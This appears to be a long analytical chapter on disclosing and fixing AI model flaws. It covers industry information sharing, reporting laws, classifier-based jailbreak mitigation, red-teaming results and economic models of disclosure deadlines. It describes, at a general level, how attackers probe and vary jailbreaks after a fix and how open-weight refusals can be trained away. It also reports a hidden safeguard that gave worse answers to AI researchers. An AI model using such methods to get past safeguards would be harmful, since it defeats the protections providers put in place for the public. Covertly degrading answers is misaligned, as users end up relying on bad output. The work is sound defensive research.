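Leading developers tell one another about flaws mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, and the Forum's director told the US Congress in June 2026 that it had six members (Meserole, 2026). xAI and the Chinese developers of open-weight models were not among them.

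According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about flaws such as jailbreaks, about attempts to break into models or tamper with them, and about dangerous abilities that a developer discovers in its own model. Participation is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a review of AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how the companies were using the agreement.

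The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged information about security flaws and whole collections of jailbreaks. The Forum credits this with helping them improve their safeguards. The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws the members shared, how soon after discovery they shared them, or whether any particular fix followed. The Forum also planned a trial with other leading developers.

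Membership in the Forum doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Google is a member, yet FAR.AI got past Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards with published techniques that other members' models withstood. Either the members had not shared their defences or Google had not adopted them.

Members also use the Forum to protect their businesses. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information about rivals who train models on the outputs of American ones. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two declined to comment. Sharing is easier here because all three lose money to the copying and none has to admit that its safeguards failed.

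The Forum is also working on the disputes over severity that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. It has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, using much the same criteria as the draft from Anthropic and its partners. Each of the four criteria gets a score from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The most important is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools. If companies adopt the scale, a finder could send them all the same assessment, and any company that disagreed would have to explain why. The Forum advises against relying on the scale until the Forum has considered comments, which are due by 21 December.

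A second group wants to include more of the industry. In August 2026, more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the usual reporting channels don't suit AI agents, because there may be no faulty code to patch when an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have. He expects near misses to be the most useful reports, since companies rarely publish them. SAFE is still a proposal, and its backers have asked for help writing the rules.

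### Government bodies and legal duties

Finders can also go to organisations that accept reports about any company's products. The best known in the US are CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has decades of experience helping several companies fix the same software flaw. Both have begun to handle AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues found that the AI field makes too little use of these organisations, and that AI researchers are less likely than software security experts to have heard of them.

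*AI Integrity* proposes a permanent centre, like those that banks and other industries already have, where AI developers and data-centre operators would share information with American security agencies. The paper's main criticism of the Forum's agreement is that government takes no part in it and companies lack the legal protection to share sensitive information. The agencies in the proposed centre would be the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the office that oversees US intelligence. Some of these keep software flaws secret for their own use, so a foreign developer, or an American one with foreign customers, might hesitate to join.

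Some laws require organisations to accept reports from outsiders. Longpre and colleagues mention the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software makers, and its NIS 2 Directive, which covers critical infrastructure. In the US, civilian federal agencies and their IT contractors must have disclosure policies. These rules make it easier for a finder to reach the organisation responsible, but they don't require that organisation to warn others.

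Laws that require AI companies to report problems mostly concern harm that has already happened. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 sets a similar duty for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, once the rules for those systems apply. Serious incidents include those that lead to a death or severe disruption of critical infrastructure.

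A sample safety policy from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to their severity. The policy is based mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI model providers.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law's definition of such an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so a working jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm would not normally count.

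The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to imposing a duty to report flaws. From 11 September 2026, it requires makers of software and connected devices to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. This could cover an ordinary bug in an AI application that customers install, but it is less clear how far the law applies to jailbreaks of hosted models.

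All these reports go to public authorities, which might not pass on the details. None of these laws gives a provider a general duty to tell rivals that their models have the same flaw.

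## How an AI flaw is fixed and how long the fix lasts

When a company accepts a report of a jailbreak, its staff first have to reproduce the jailbreak. Even a working jailbreak often fails, so a tester who gives up after a few tries may dismiss a real flaw.

### From a confirmed report to a release

OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. The quickest mitigation is usually to update a classifier. Staff collect or generate many variants of the jailbreak, add a large sample of harmless requests, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. An input classifier screens the user's request before the model answers, and an output classifier screens the answer as the model writes it.

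A provider can also retrain the model itself to refuse, but this takes longer. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) states that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A third option is to restrict who can use the model's riskiest abilities. OpenAI does this with GPT-5.6, reserving the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity abilities for defenders it trusts.

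Before release, staff check how often the new classifier refuses harmless requests. The classifier gives each request a score, and the provider blocks everything above a cutoff. A lower cutoff stops more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless requests. If a service receives ten million harmless requests a day, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.1% means 10,000 refusals a day. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

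Fable 5 came back 19 days after the export controls took it offline. That period included a review with the government, so the engineering may have taken less time. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. When the classifier blocks a request, users now get a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. OpenAI similarly lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A wrongful refusal is less of a problem for users who can still get an answer from another model, so the provider can set a stricter cutoff.

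Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Some reports may not lead to a fix. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a researcher's unconfirmed claim that a jailbreak described in July still works on Anthropic's chatbots and that nobody answers emails about it.

### Why related jailbreaks survive

A code patch corrects an error in a known place. Once a programmer has changed the line that leaked the titles of the sourdough conversations, the leak stops, however the attacker words his request. (The programmer may still have made the same mistake elsewhere.)

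A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to correct. A classifier that blocks jailbreaks learns from examples, and its maker can't be sure what it has learned. After training on prompts about a foul-mouthed pirate, it may block role-play that leads to swearing, or only role-play about pirates. In the second case, an attacker can still succeed by changing the pirate to a parrot.

*aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of AI models' safety, tested models against static jailbreaks and against a program that keeps revising its prompt until it succeeds. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the model resisted better.

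| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Program that revises its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |

On the fixed jailbreaks, Grok looks as safe as Claude. A provider that retests only the prompts in its bug reports could therefore think its model is much safer than it is.

Newer versions of all four models have since come out, but FAR.AI saw something similar when it tested newer ones in July 2026. According to its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a random search through combinations of published techniques found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When experts steered the search, they found 385 and 231. (Together, these make up the totals given earlier.)

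Researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing their requests in an unusual style. One of them, Piercosma Bisconti, says in The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* that nearly any other style could work too. If so, blocking one style would do little to prevent such attacks.

Earlier, we counted two jailbreaks as the same flaw if one fix would stop both, so a variant that survives a fix counts as a different flaw. A provider could truthfully say it has fixed every jailbreak reported to it, even if attackers always have one that works.

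### Blocking a family of jailbreaks from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a provider could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only one example. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each of six known techniques. They then tested five defences based on these imitations against new prompts that used the same techniques and against versions they had altered, as an attacker might after a fix.

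The best defence retrained an input classifier on the imitations. Averaged over three models, it cut the success rate of the original techniques by 99.6% and that of the altered versions by 93.6%, and it refused only slightly more harmless requests. Producing more imitations of each example greatly improved this defence. Another defence, which filtered out particular patterns of text, worked well against the original techniques but considerably worse against the altered ones.

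These experiments used models from 2024, two of them small. The researchers also chose the alterations in advance, whereas real attackers can keep changing a prompt until it works.

The method also depends on the provider seeing a jailbreak at least once. Peng and colleagues assumed that a provider can recognise harmful answers, even if only after sending them. But an unused jailbreak produces no harmful answers, and The Indian Express reports that some people hoard jailbreaks so that companies won't block them.

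### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Piet and colleagues measured what happens to a classifier when its maker stops updating it. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 texts from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten of these texts at random. Each draw was equally likely to favour the texts with the most votes, as a newcomer might, or those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. Most of the other jailbreaks came from forums and collection sites, and the researchers relabelled them because many of the original labels were wrong.

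A classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week in two ways. In one, people labelled all the new requests. In the other, the classifier labelled them itself, and the researchers added its guesses to the training data as if they were correct. The table shows the results over the whole period, with each classifier set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests.

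| Training | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| First month only | 4.2% |
| Every week, with labels from people | 0.3% |
| Every week, with the classifier's own labels | 0.3% |

If a service received a million requests, of which 1,000 were jailbreaks, the unchanged classifier would miss 42 jailbreaks and the retrained one would miss 3. Each would also flag about 1,000 harmless requests, so roughly half of its flags would be wrong.

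Training a classifier on its own labels works only if new jailbreaks are similar enough to old ones for it to label most of them correctly. It also requires enough human-labelled data at the start. When people labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month, the self-trained classifier missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, even when the researchers let it wrongly flag 0.3% of harmless requests. A classifier trained on human labels throughout missed 0.2%.

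Against two automated attack methods unlike anything in the data, the self-taught classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that had produced harmful answers. So Piet and colleagues built a second detector that looks at what a prompt does instead of how it reads. When an answer seems harmful, this detector separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries that jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. But it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests in the main dataset, so it is better suited to alerting staff than to blocking users automatically.

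The low miss rates probably depend partly on how the researchers built the dataset. Because most of the jailbreaks came from only 76 texts, the same ones kept reappearing with different harmful requests attached. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the classifier. In practice, attackers would abandon a text once it stopped working and write another. The results therefore show that regular retraining helps against people who copy public jailbreaks, but they are much weaker evidence that it helps against people who write their own.

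### Tests of newer classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic developed to defend against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered a bounty for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. The classifiers withstood an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts (plausibly anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400), but they refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

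Further testing showed that classifiers miss some harmful answers when they don't also read the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore tested classifiers that read the request and the answer together (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got detailed answers to at least six of eight weapons questions.

| System | Test prompts | Serious jailbreaks | Per million prompts | Worked on all eight questions |
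|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a better classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The final version of the defence first checks the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the original defence.

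The safety improvement is less certain than the savings. If the final version were no better than the system in the third row, there would be a 48% chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 prompts. If it were no better than the system in the first row, the chance would be 12%. The bounty's rules and questions also changed between some of the tests. The zero in the third row covers only the bounty's participants. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. All the researchers worked at Anthropic.

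Government testers have found that safeguards are improving but can still be bypassed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. They compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards with a publicly known jailbreak, but more than seven hours for the later model, which required a new one.

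This progress is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. More capable models were barely more resistant than less capable ones. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

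OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It also reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It found more in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's report. The institute's testers had extensive inside access to the system, so an outsider would probably need longer. FAR.AI, which relied on published techniques,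 found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. In February 2026, the institute also announced that it had an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

A provider can't expect any one fix to last indefinitely, but it can reduce how much of the time attackers have a working jailbreak. Suppose that attackers take D days on average to find a new jailbreak after each fix, and that the provider takes R days to notice and block it. Attackers then have a working jailbreak for a share of the time equal to

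R / (D + R).

If D is 20 and R is 5, the share is 20%. Doubling D to 40 cuts it to about 11%, and so does halving R. If stronger safeguards raised D from one day to 40, as in the institute's fortyfold comparison, the share would fall from 83% to 11%. (This is only a rough guide, because hours of expert work don't translate directly into days on the calendar.)

### What attackers learn from a fix

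Even an attacker who had never heard of a flaw can find it by seeing which lines of code a patch changed, and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. The change OpenAI made to its public code after the Whisper Leak report could have helped attackers in this way.

A fix to a hosted model reveals less, because attackers can't see the classifier, only that a prompt that worked yesterday is now refused. One refusal is weak evidence, but after ten in a row an attacker can be fairly sure the provider has blocked his method and can start testing variants.

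Suppose that the jailbreak worked half the time before the fix, and that the fix reduces the success of variants by 93.6%, as in the 2024 experiments. A variant then works 3.2% of the time. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 22 for a better than even chance of success, which might take an afternoon. If the provider suspends accounts after five blocked requests, he needs five accounts. The provider can also train the classifier on these attempts, so a careless attacker may find that the variants he planned to use are blocked.

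Telling users that a classifier blocked their request makes testing easier for attackers, who no longer have to guess whether a refusal was bad luck. A provider could avoid this by secretly giving a worse answer. Anthropic originally did this with Fable 5 when users asked for help developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company apologised after an outcry and said it would make the safeguard visible. A hidden safeguard is harder to probe, but a legitimate user who triggers it may unknowingly rely on a bad answer.

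### Copies and products that stay unprotected

Many companies run AI software, including programs that load models and connect them to company data, on their own servers and have to install each patch themselves. If a fifth of the remaining companies install a patch each week, 41% will still lack it after four weeks. An attacker who works out the bug from the patch in a few days will have plenty of targets. Companies that have modified the program may take longest, because they have to check that the patch doesn't break their changes.

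Fixes that depend on a new version of a model can also reach users at different times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, says that ChatGPT would get new versions of the models, while OpenAI's programming tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product continued to use the July versions. If OpenAI had fixed a flaw only by retraining the August models, users of Codex and ChatGPT Work would have had to wait for the fix, though the different versions don't mean that the July models had an unfixed flaw.

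Outside developers may stay on an old version of a model for much longer, because a new one can change how their product behaves. The delay matters most for prompt injection, where much of the improvement comes from retraining. In OpenAI's tests with known attacks hidden in search results and the output of other tools, GPT-5.1 scored 0.42 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91. If the scores are the share of attacks that each model resisted, GPT-5.1 failed about six times as often. A company that still uses GPT-5.1 in its recruitment software would have to add its own precautions, such as limiting what the model can do.

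Published weights are even harder to protect, because the provider can't patch existing copies and, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, anyone with a copy can turn off any separate classifiers. According to Davies, open models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Yet Qwen3.5, a family of Chinese models with published weights, did better than Claude 4.5 in the *aiXamine* tests, scoring 98 or 99 even against the program that revises its prompts. This resistance helps a company that uses Qwen3.5 in a customer chatbot, because its customers can only send prompts. An attacker who downloads the model can instead train the refusals away.

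## When to disclose a flaw

A finder who has reported a flaw has to decide when to make it public. While she waits, more attackers may learn of it in secret. Publishing lets everyone learn of it but also puts pressure on the provider to fix it. The better choice depends mainly on how fast knowledge of the flaw would spread among attackers in secret and how much sooner the provider would act if the flaw were public.

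### Ten public days or thirty secret ones

Suppose that if she publishes at once, 200 attackers can use the flaw for the 10 days until the provider fixes it. That makes 2,000 attacker-days. If she agrees to a 30-day embargo instead, only 2 attackers know of the flaw at the start, and g more learn of it each day. The average number of attackers over the 30 days is 2 + 15g, so the embargo costs

30 × (2 + 15g) = 60 + 450g attacker-days.

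If g is 0.1, or one new attacker every ten days, the embargo results in 105 attacker-days, about a twentieth as many as publishing. If g is 5, it results in 2,310, and publishing is better. The two policies result in the same number when g is about 4.3. At that rate, 131 attackers would know of the flaw by the last day.

A longer embargo lets in more attackers and gives each of them more time. The harm from a 15-day embargo would be 30 + 112.5g, which breaks even at a g of about 17.5. Halving the embargo therefore roughly quadruples the growth at which it breaks even.

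The number of attackers may also grow faster as more people spread word of the flaw. In the contagion model, starting with two attackers, a growth rate of 0.1 a day produces about 380 attacker-days over 30 days, while a rate of 0.2 produces about 4,020. An embargo results in as many attacker-days as publication if the number of attackers doubles every four days.

The finder rarely knows g. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5 and a 90% chance that it is 0.1, an embargo results in about 326 attacker-days on average. She should publish at once only if she puts the chance that g is 5 above 86%. The threshold is this high because publishing at once when g is 0.1 adds 1,895 attacker-days, far more than the 310 added by an embargo when g is 5.

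She could also start with an embargo and publish if she sees signs that attackers have the flaw, but this works only if she sees them early. If g is 5 and publication still brings a fix within 10 days, publishing on day 5 prevents about 240 attacker-days. From day 11, it is better for her to wait for the planned fix.

Counting attacker-days leaves out the precautions users can take themselves. A company that hears its recruitment software is open to prompt injection can stop the software from sending emails until the provider has a fix. If half of all users take such a precaution on the first day, the harm from the 2,000 attacker-days falls by about half, and the break-even g falls from 4.3 to 2.1.

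The case for publishing also depends on the provider needing 30 days to fix the flaw if it is kept private but only 10 if it is made public. If the fix took 10 days either way, the harm under the embargo would be 20 + 50g, and publishing would be better only if g were above about 40.

### Why a provider delays

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator and a software vendor. The coordinator, an organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center, acts in the public interest and sets a protected period before it publishes the flaw. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. A quick patch costs more to develop, and the vendor bears all of that cost, while customers bear much of the loss from attacks. The vendor therefore tends to take longer than would be best overall. A publication deadline makes delay more expensive for the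 vendor, because attacks become more common after publication and the vendor bears part of the losses.

In an invented example, fixing a flaw in t days costs the provider $900,000/t, so a 30-day fix costs $30,000 and a 90-day fix costs $10,000. Attacks cause losses of $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day between publication and the fix. The provider bears a ninth of these losses, through refunds and lost customers.

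| Deadline | Day of the fix | Cost of the fix | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 28 | $32,000 | $285,000 | $316,000 |
| 14 days | 28 | $32,000 | $159,000 | $190,000 |
| 30 days | 30 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| 60 days | 60 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| None | 90 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |

Without a deadline, the provider waits until day 90, after which another day's delay would cost it more in losses than it saved on the fix. With a 30-day deadline, it releases the fix on the last day. Finishing a day earlier would add about $1,000 to the cost of the fix and prevent only $111 in losses, while finishing a day late would save a little under $1,000 on the fix and add $1,111 in losses. A 14-day deadline is too short. The provider would rather miss it than pay to finish that quickly, so users face public attacks for two weeks without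 a fix.

An intermediate deadline is therefore best in this example, as it is in Arora and colleagues' model. But a deadline works only if publication would make things worse for the provider. If attackers already know of the flaw, and losses are $10,000 a day whether or not anyone publishes it, the provider takes 28 days to fix it whatever the deadline, even though nine and a half days would be best for everyone together.

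A deadline also has less effect on a provider that bears little of the loss, as may happen when a jailbreak mostly harms strangers. A provider that bears only a hundredth of the loss takes 300 days to fix the flaw without a deadline, and 95 days even if the flaw is published immediately. The best deadline is therefore 95 days, because the provider would miss any shorter one. This rewards the provider for caring less about the victims, so coordinators may need to put another kind of pressure on such providers, such as fines.

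People who find a flaw may use the software themselves. *To Disclose or Not?*, by Nizovtsev and Thursby, shows that full public disclosure can be an equilibrium among users who want only to limit their own losses, without any desire for credit or grudge against the vendor. A company that finds a flaw in software it relies on may prefer a short period of public attacks to a long wait for a patch.

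### Users who do not install the fix

A fix for conventional software helps only those who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. *Network Security* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2010) includes both effects in a model of a vendor that chooses its disclosure policy and how much to spend on security.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of falling victim to an attack if the vendor keeps the flaw secret and releases no patch. Releasing a patch cuts that risk to zero for users who install it but raises it to 50% for those who don't. The average risk falls only if more than 80% of users install the patch, and the rest are worse off either way.

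Canann (2019), in *Essays in Applied and Computational Game Theory*, adds a profit-seeking attacker, who can search for an unknown flaw, use one that the vendor has revealed by releasing an update, or give up. Users decide whether the update is worth the trouble of installing. Those with little to lose from an attack won't install it, so they prefer that the vendor not reveal the flaw.

The table shows a simplified version with one flaw and 1,000 users, each worth $10 to the attacker. If the vendor releases an update, 60% of the users install it.

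| Vendor's policy | Victims if a search costs $50,000 | Victims if a search costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 0 | 1,000 |
| Releases an update | 400 | 400 |

When searching takes a lot of effort, the attacker wouldn't look for the flaw himself, so the update gives him 400 victims he would not otherwise have had. When searching takes little effort, he attacks anyway, and the update protects most of his targets. Canann concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only if searching takes little effort and enough users want to update. In 2017 the WannaCry attacks infected more than 300,000 computers, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw they exploited.

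AI agents make it easier to search for flaws, which strengthens the case for disclosure in Canann's model. Landolt and colleagues draw the less comforting conclusion that easier searching reduces not only the harm of publishing a flaw but also the benefit of keeping it secret. An embargo gives defenders a head start only if attackers don't yet know of the flaw, and attackers who can search with almost no effort will find it with or without an announcement.

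In these models, the vendor can't protect users without revealing something to attackers, whereas the provider of a hosted model usually can.

An older objection to disclosure may apply to AI. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, found no clear evidence that finding and patching flaws had made software much better. His data were consistent with people finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. This could mean that software has so many flaws that removing one hardly makes the next harder to find. If so, finding and patching them may not reduce the total damage from attacks.

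Fixing a single jailbreak may do little to protect a model, since variants so often survive the fix. If a model has 1,000 jailbreaks that are equally easy to find and the provider blocks one, attackers can still find the other 999. The fix then helps mainly if attackers already have that particular jailbreak. However, a retrained classifier may block hundreds of related jailbreaks at once, which would make reporting one of them much more useful.

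### Deadlines in use

Most of the well-known deadlines come from conventional software. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a guide from disclose.io, lists the deadlines of several programmes, including Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from outside researchers and reports them to vendors. The last column of the table uses the earlier example to give, for each deadline, the growth in attackers, g, at which a full-length embargo results in as many attacker-days as immediate publication (2,000).

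| Programme | Period before publication | Break-even g per day |
|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | 45 days, with extensions in some cases | 1.9 |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 if a patch is out but few users have it | 0.45 |
| ZDI | 120 days from first contact with the vendor | 0.24 |

By this measure, a 90-day embargo makes sense only if new attackers learn of the flaw less often than about once every two days. This assumes the provider takes the full 90 days to fix the flaw. Many providers will finish sooner, and the finder can usually publish once they do.

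The guide calls 90 days the industry's usual baseline, but it suggests 180 days for industrial control systems and other complex devices, and 30 for teams that release new code continuously. A hosted chatbot is much more like the software those teams release. In the example with the provider's costs, making the fix a hundred times cheaper shortens the best deadline from 30 days to 3. A finder might also set a short deadline for an interim block, such as an updated classifier, and a longer one for retraining the model.

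Many finders can't set a deadline. According to the guide, most bounty programmes let the company decide whether to publish. A finder who accepts those terms can no longer press a slow company by threatening to publish. The guide advises companies to publish their own deadlines, so that both sides know the terms before anyone submits a report.

A deadline also starts only when somebody reports the flaw. Because they receive so many worthless AI-generated submissions, bounty platforms have recently made reporting harder, for example by demanding a working attack or a deposit. Oyama and colleagues modelled such rules and found that they deter researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. In one example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Attackers then found more of the severe flaws before researchers did, and the company's costs rose by 9%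 if reviewing reports was free. If reviewing was expensive enough, the company saved money overall but still suffered more damage from attacks.

### Hosted models, shared jailbreaks and published weights

On a hosted model, where a fix protects everyone at once, the 30-day embargo in the first example prevents about 95% of the attacker-days if g is 0.1.

It prevents a much smaller share when users have to install the fix themselves. Suppose that a fifth of the remaining users install it each week, and that we count each attacker-day in proportion to the share of users still unprotected. After publication, 200 attackers then add

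200 × 7 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 7,000 attacker-days.

They add these under either policy, so the embargo reduces the total only from 9,000 to 7,105, or by about a fifth. Withholding the details for four more weeks after the fix would cut the 7,000 to about 2,870 if no attacker worked out the flaw from the patch. Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that attackers can now do this in hours rather than days or weeks, so withholding details after a fix probably protects users less than it used to.

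A jailbreak that works on several companies' models needs more coordination. Suppose that five providers need 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 days to block it, and that one new attacker learns of it each day. If everyone keeps quiet until the last provider has finished, the total across the five models is 1,325 attacker-days. If the first provider publishes the details when it finishes on day 10, and the others hurry to finish by day 20, the total is 7,350.

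The fastest provider should fix its own model immediately and leave the details out of any announcement. But the finder can't wait indefinitely for a company that doesn't reply. A common deadline gives the slower companies time to act and stops any one of them from keeping the other companies' users uninformed for months.

Once a model's weights are published, no fix can reach the copies attackers already have, so disclosing a flaw can't shorten the time they can use it. Keeping the flaw secret can only delay its spread. If 200 people would eventually want the flaw and 2 have it now, all 200 will have it in about 40 days if g is 5. If g is 0.1, it will take more than five years, and few people may still be running the model by then.

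What the finder should do depends on whether the people running the model want protection. If they do, as with prompt injection, telling them early does some good. If the flaw is a jailbreak that people use on their own copies, the finder could keep its text permanently private, sending it only to the developer, who can train the next version to resist it.

### Partial disclosure

A finder can also publish some of the facts and withhold the rest.

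| What the finder publishes | How it helps defenders | How it helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | Users can ask the provider about it | They know that a search can succeed |
| Its severity | Users can decide how urgently to act | They know whether a search is worth the effort |
| The method | Other providers can look for the same weakness | They know where to search |
| A working example | Providers can confirm the flaw and test their fixes | They can attack without searching |

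Even the first level can make rediscovery more likely. If an announcement raises rivals' combined rate of finding the flaw from 0.5 to 1.5 a year, the chance that one of them finds it within 90 days rises from 12% to 31%. A severity rating may make this worse by attracting the most capable attackers to the most dangerous flaws.

Announcing that a flaw exists may still be worthwhile if it makes the provider fix the flaw sooner. Suppose that two attackers know of a flaw at the start of a 30-day embargo and one more learns of it each day. Adding up the days that each attacker knows of the flaw before it is fixed gives 510 attacker-days. If an announcement brings the fix forward to day 20, the total is lower as long as fewer than 2.35 new attackers a day learn of the flaw.

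Attackers who read an announcement also know that other attackers can read it, which can help them coordinate. A vague statement that a provider has a serious problem could help attackers in this way without helping users, whereas a statement that users should disconnect a particular tool gives them something to do. Publishing the date of the fix could lead people who have been saving the flaw for later to use it before then.

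Doubt about whether a jailbreak works slows its spread. A published working example removes most of that doubt because readers can test it themselves. The provider needs the same example to reproduce the flaw, but the finder can send it privately.

For many jailbreaks, a description of the method is nearly as useful to attackers as a working prompt. Anyone who reads that a chatbot will swear when it plays a pirate can write the prompt themselves. Turning a software bug, such as a program mishandling the length of a message, into an attack can take considerable skill, though AI models increasingly provide it. A finder who would describe a software bug but not publish the exploit might therefore need to withhold the method as well if the flaw is a jailbreak.

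A cautious finder could announce that a flaw exists before it is fixed only if users can protect themselves, and publish the attack method once the provider has blocked the obvious variants. She could share her example of the attack with affected providers from the start and perhaps never publish it. Withholding the example would make her claims harder for outsiders to check, so an organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center might have to confirm them.

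### Giving defenders a capable model first

AI developers face a similar decision when a new model is good at finding flaws in ordinary software. They can release it to everyone at once, or give defenders access before attackers. Anthropic chose early access in Project Glasswing, which let selected partners use the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues built a game to work out when such a head start is worthwhile and how long it should last.

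The game has three players: an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and announces how many weeks the defender will have the new model before the attacker gets it. It can choose zero, which means a public release, or keep the model from both sides. The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three flaws for 48 weeks, and each can take one action a week.

The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Users install the patch at a steady pace, and all of them have it after nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, which he can use every week against users who don't have the patch. Once the patch is out, he can also derive an exploit from it without searching for the flaw.

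Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on the player's AI model, except the release of a tested patch, which always succeeds and takes one week. For example, the estimated chance of building an exploit is 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview. With Opus 4.6, building one therefore takes 1/0.14, or about seven weeks, on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives the averages below.

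| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks until the patch is out | Weeks until the exploit works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

When both sides switch to the better model, both get faster, but the attacker's lead grows from one and a half weeks to about three weeks. When only the defender has the better model, the patch usually comes out first.

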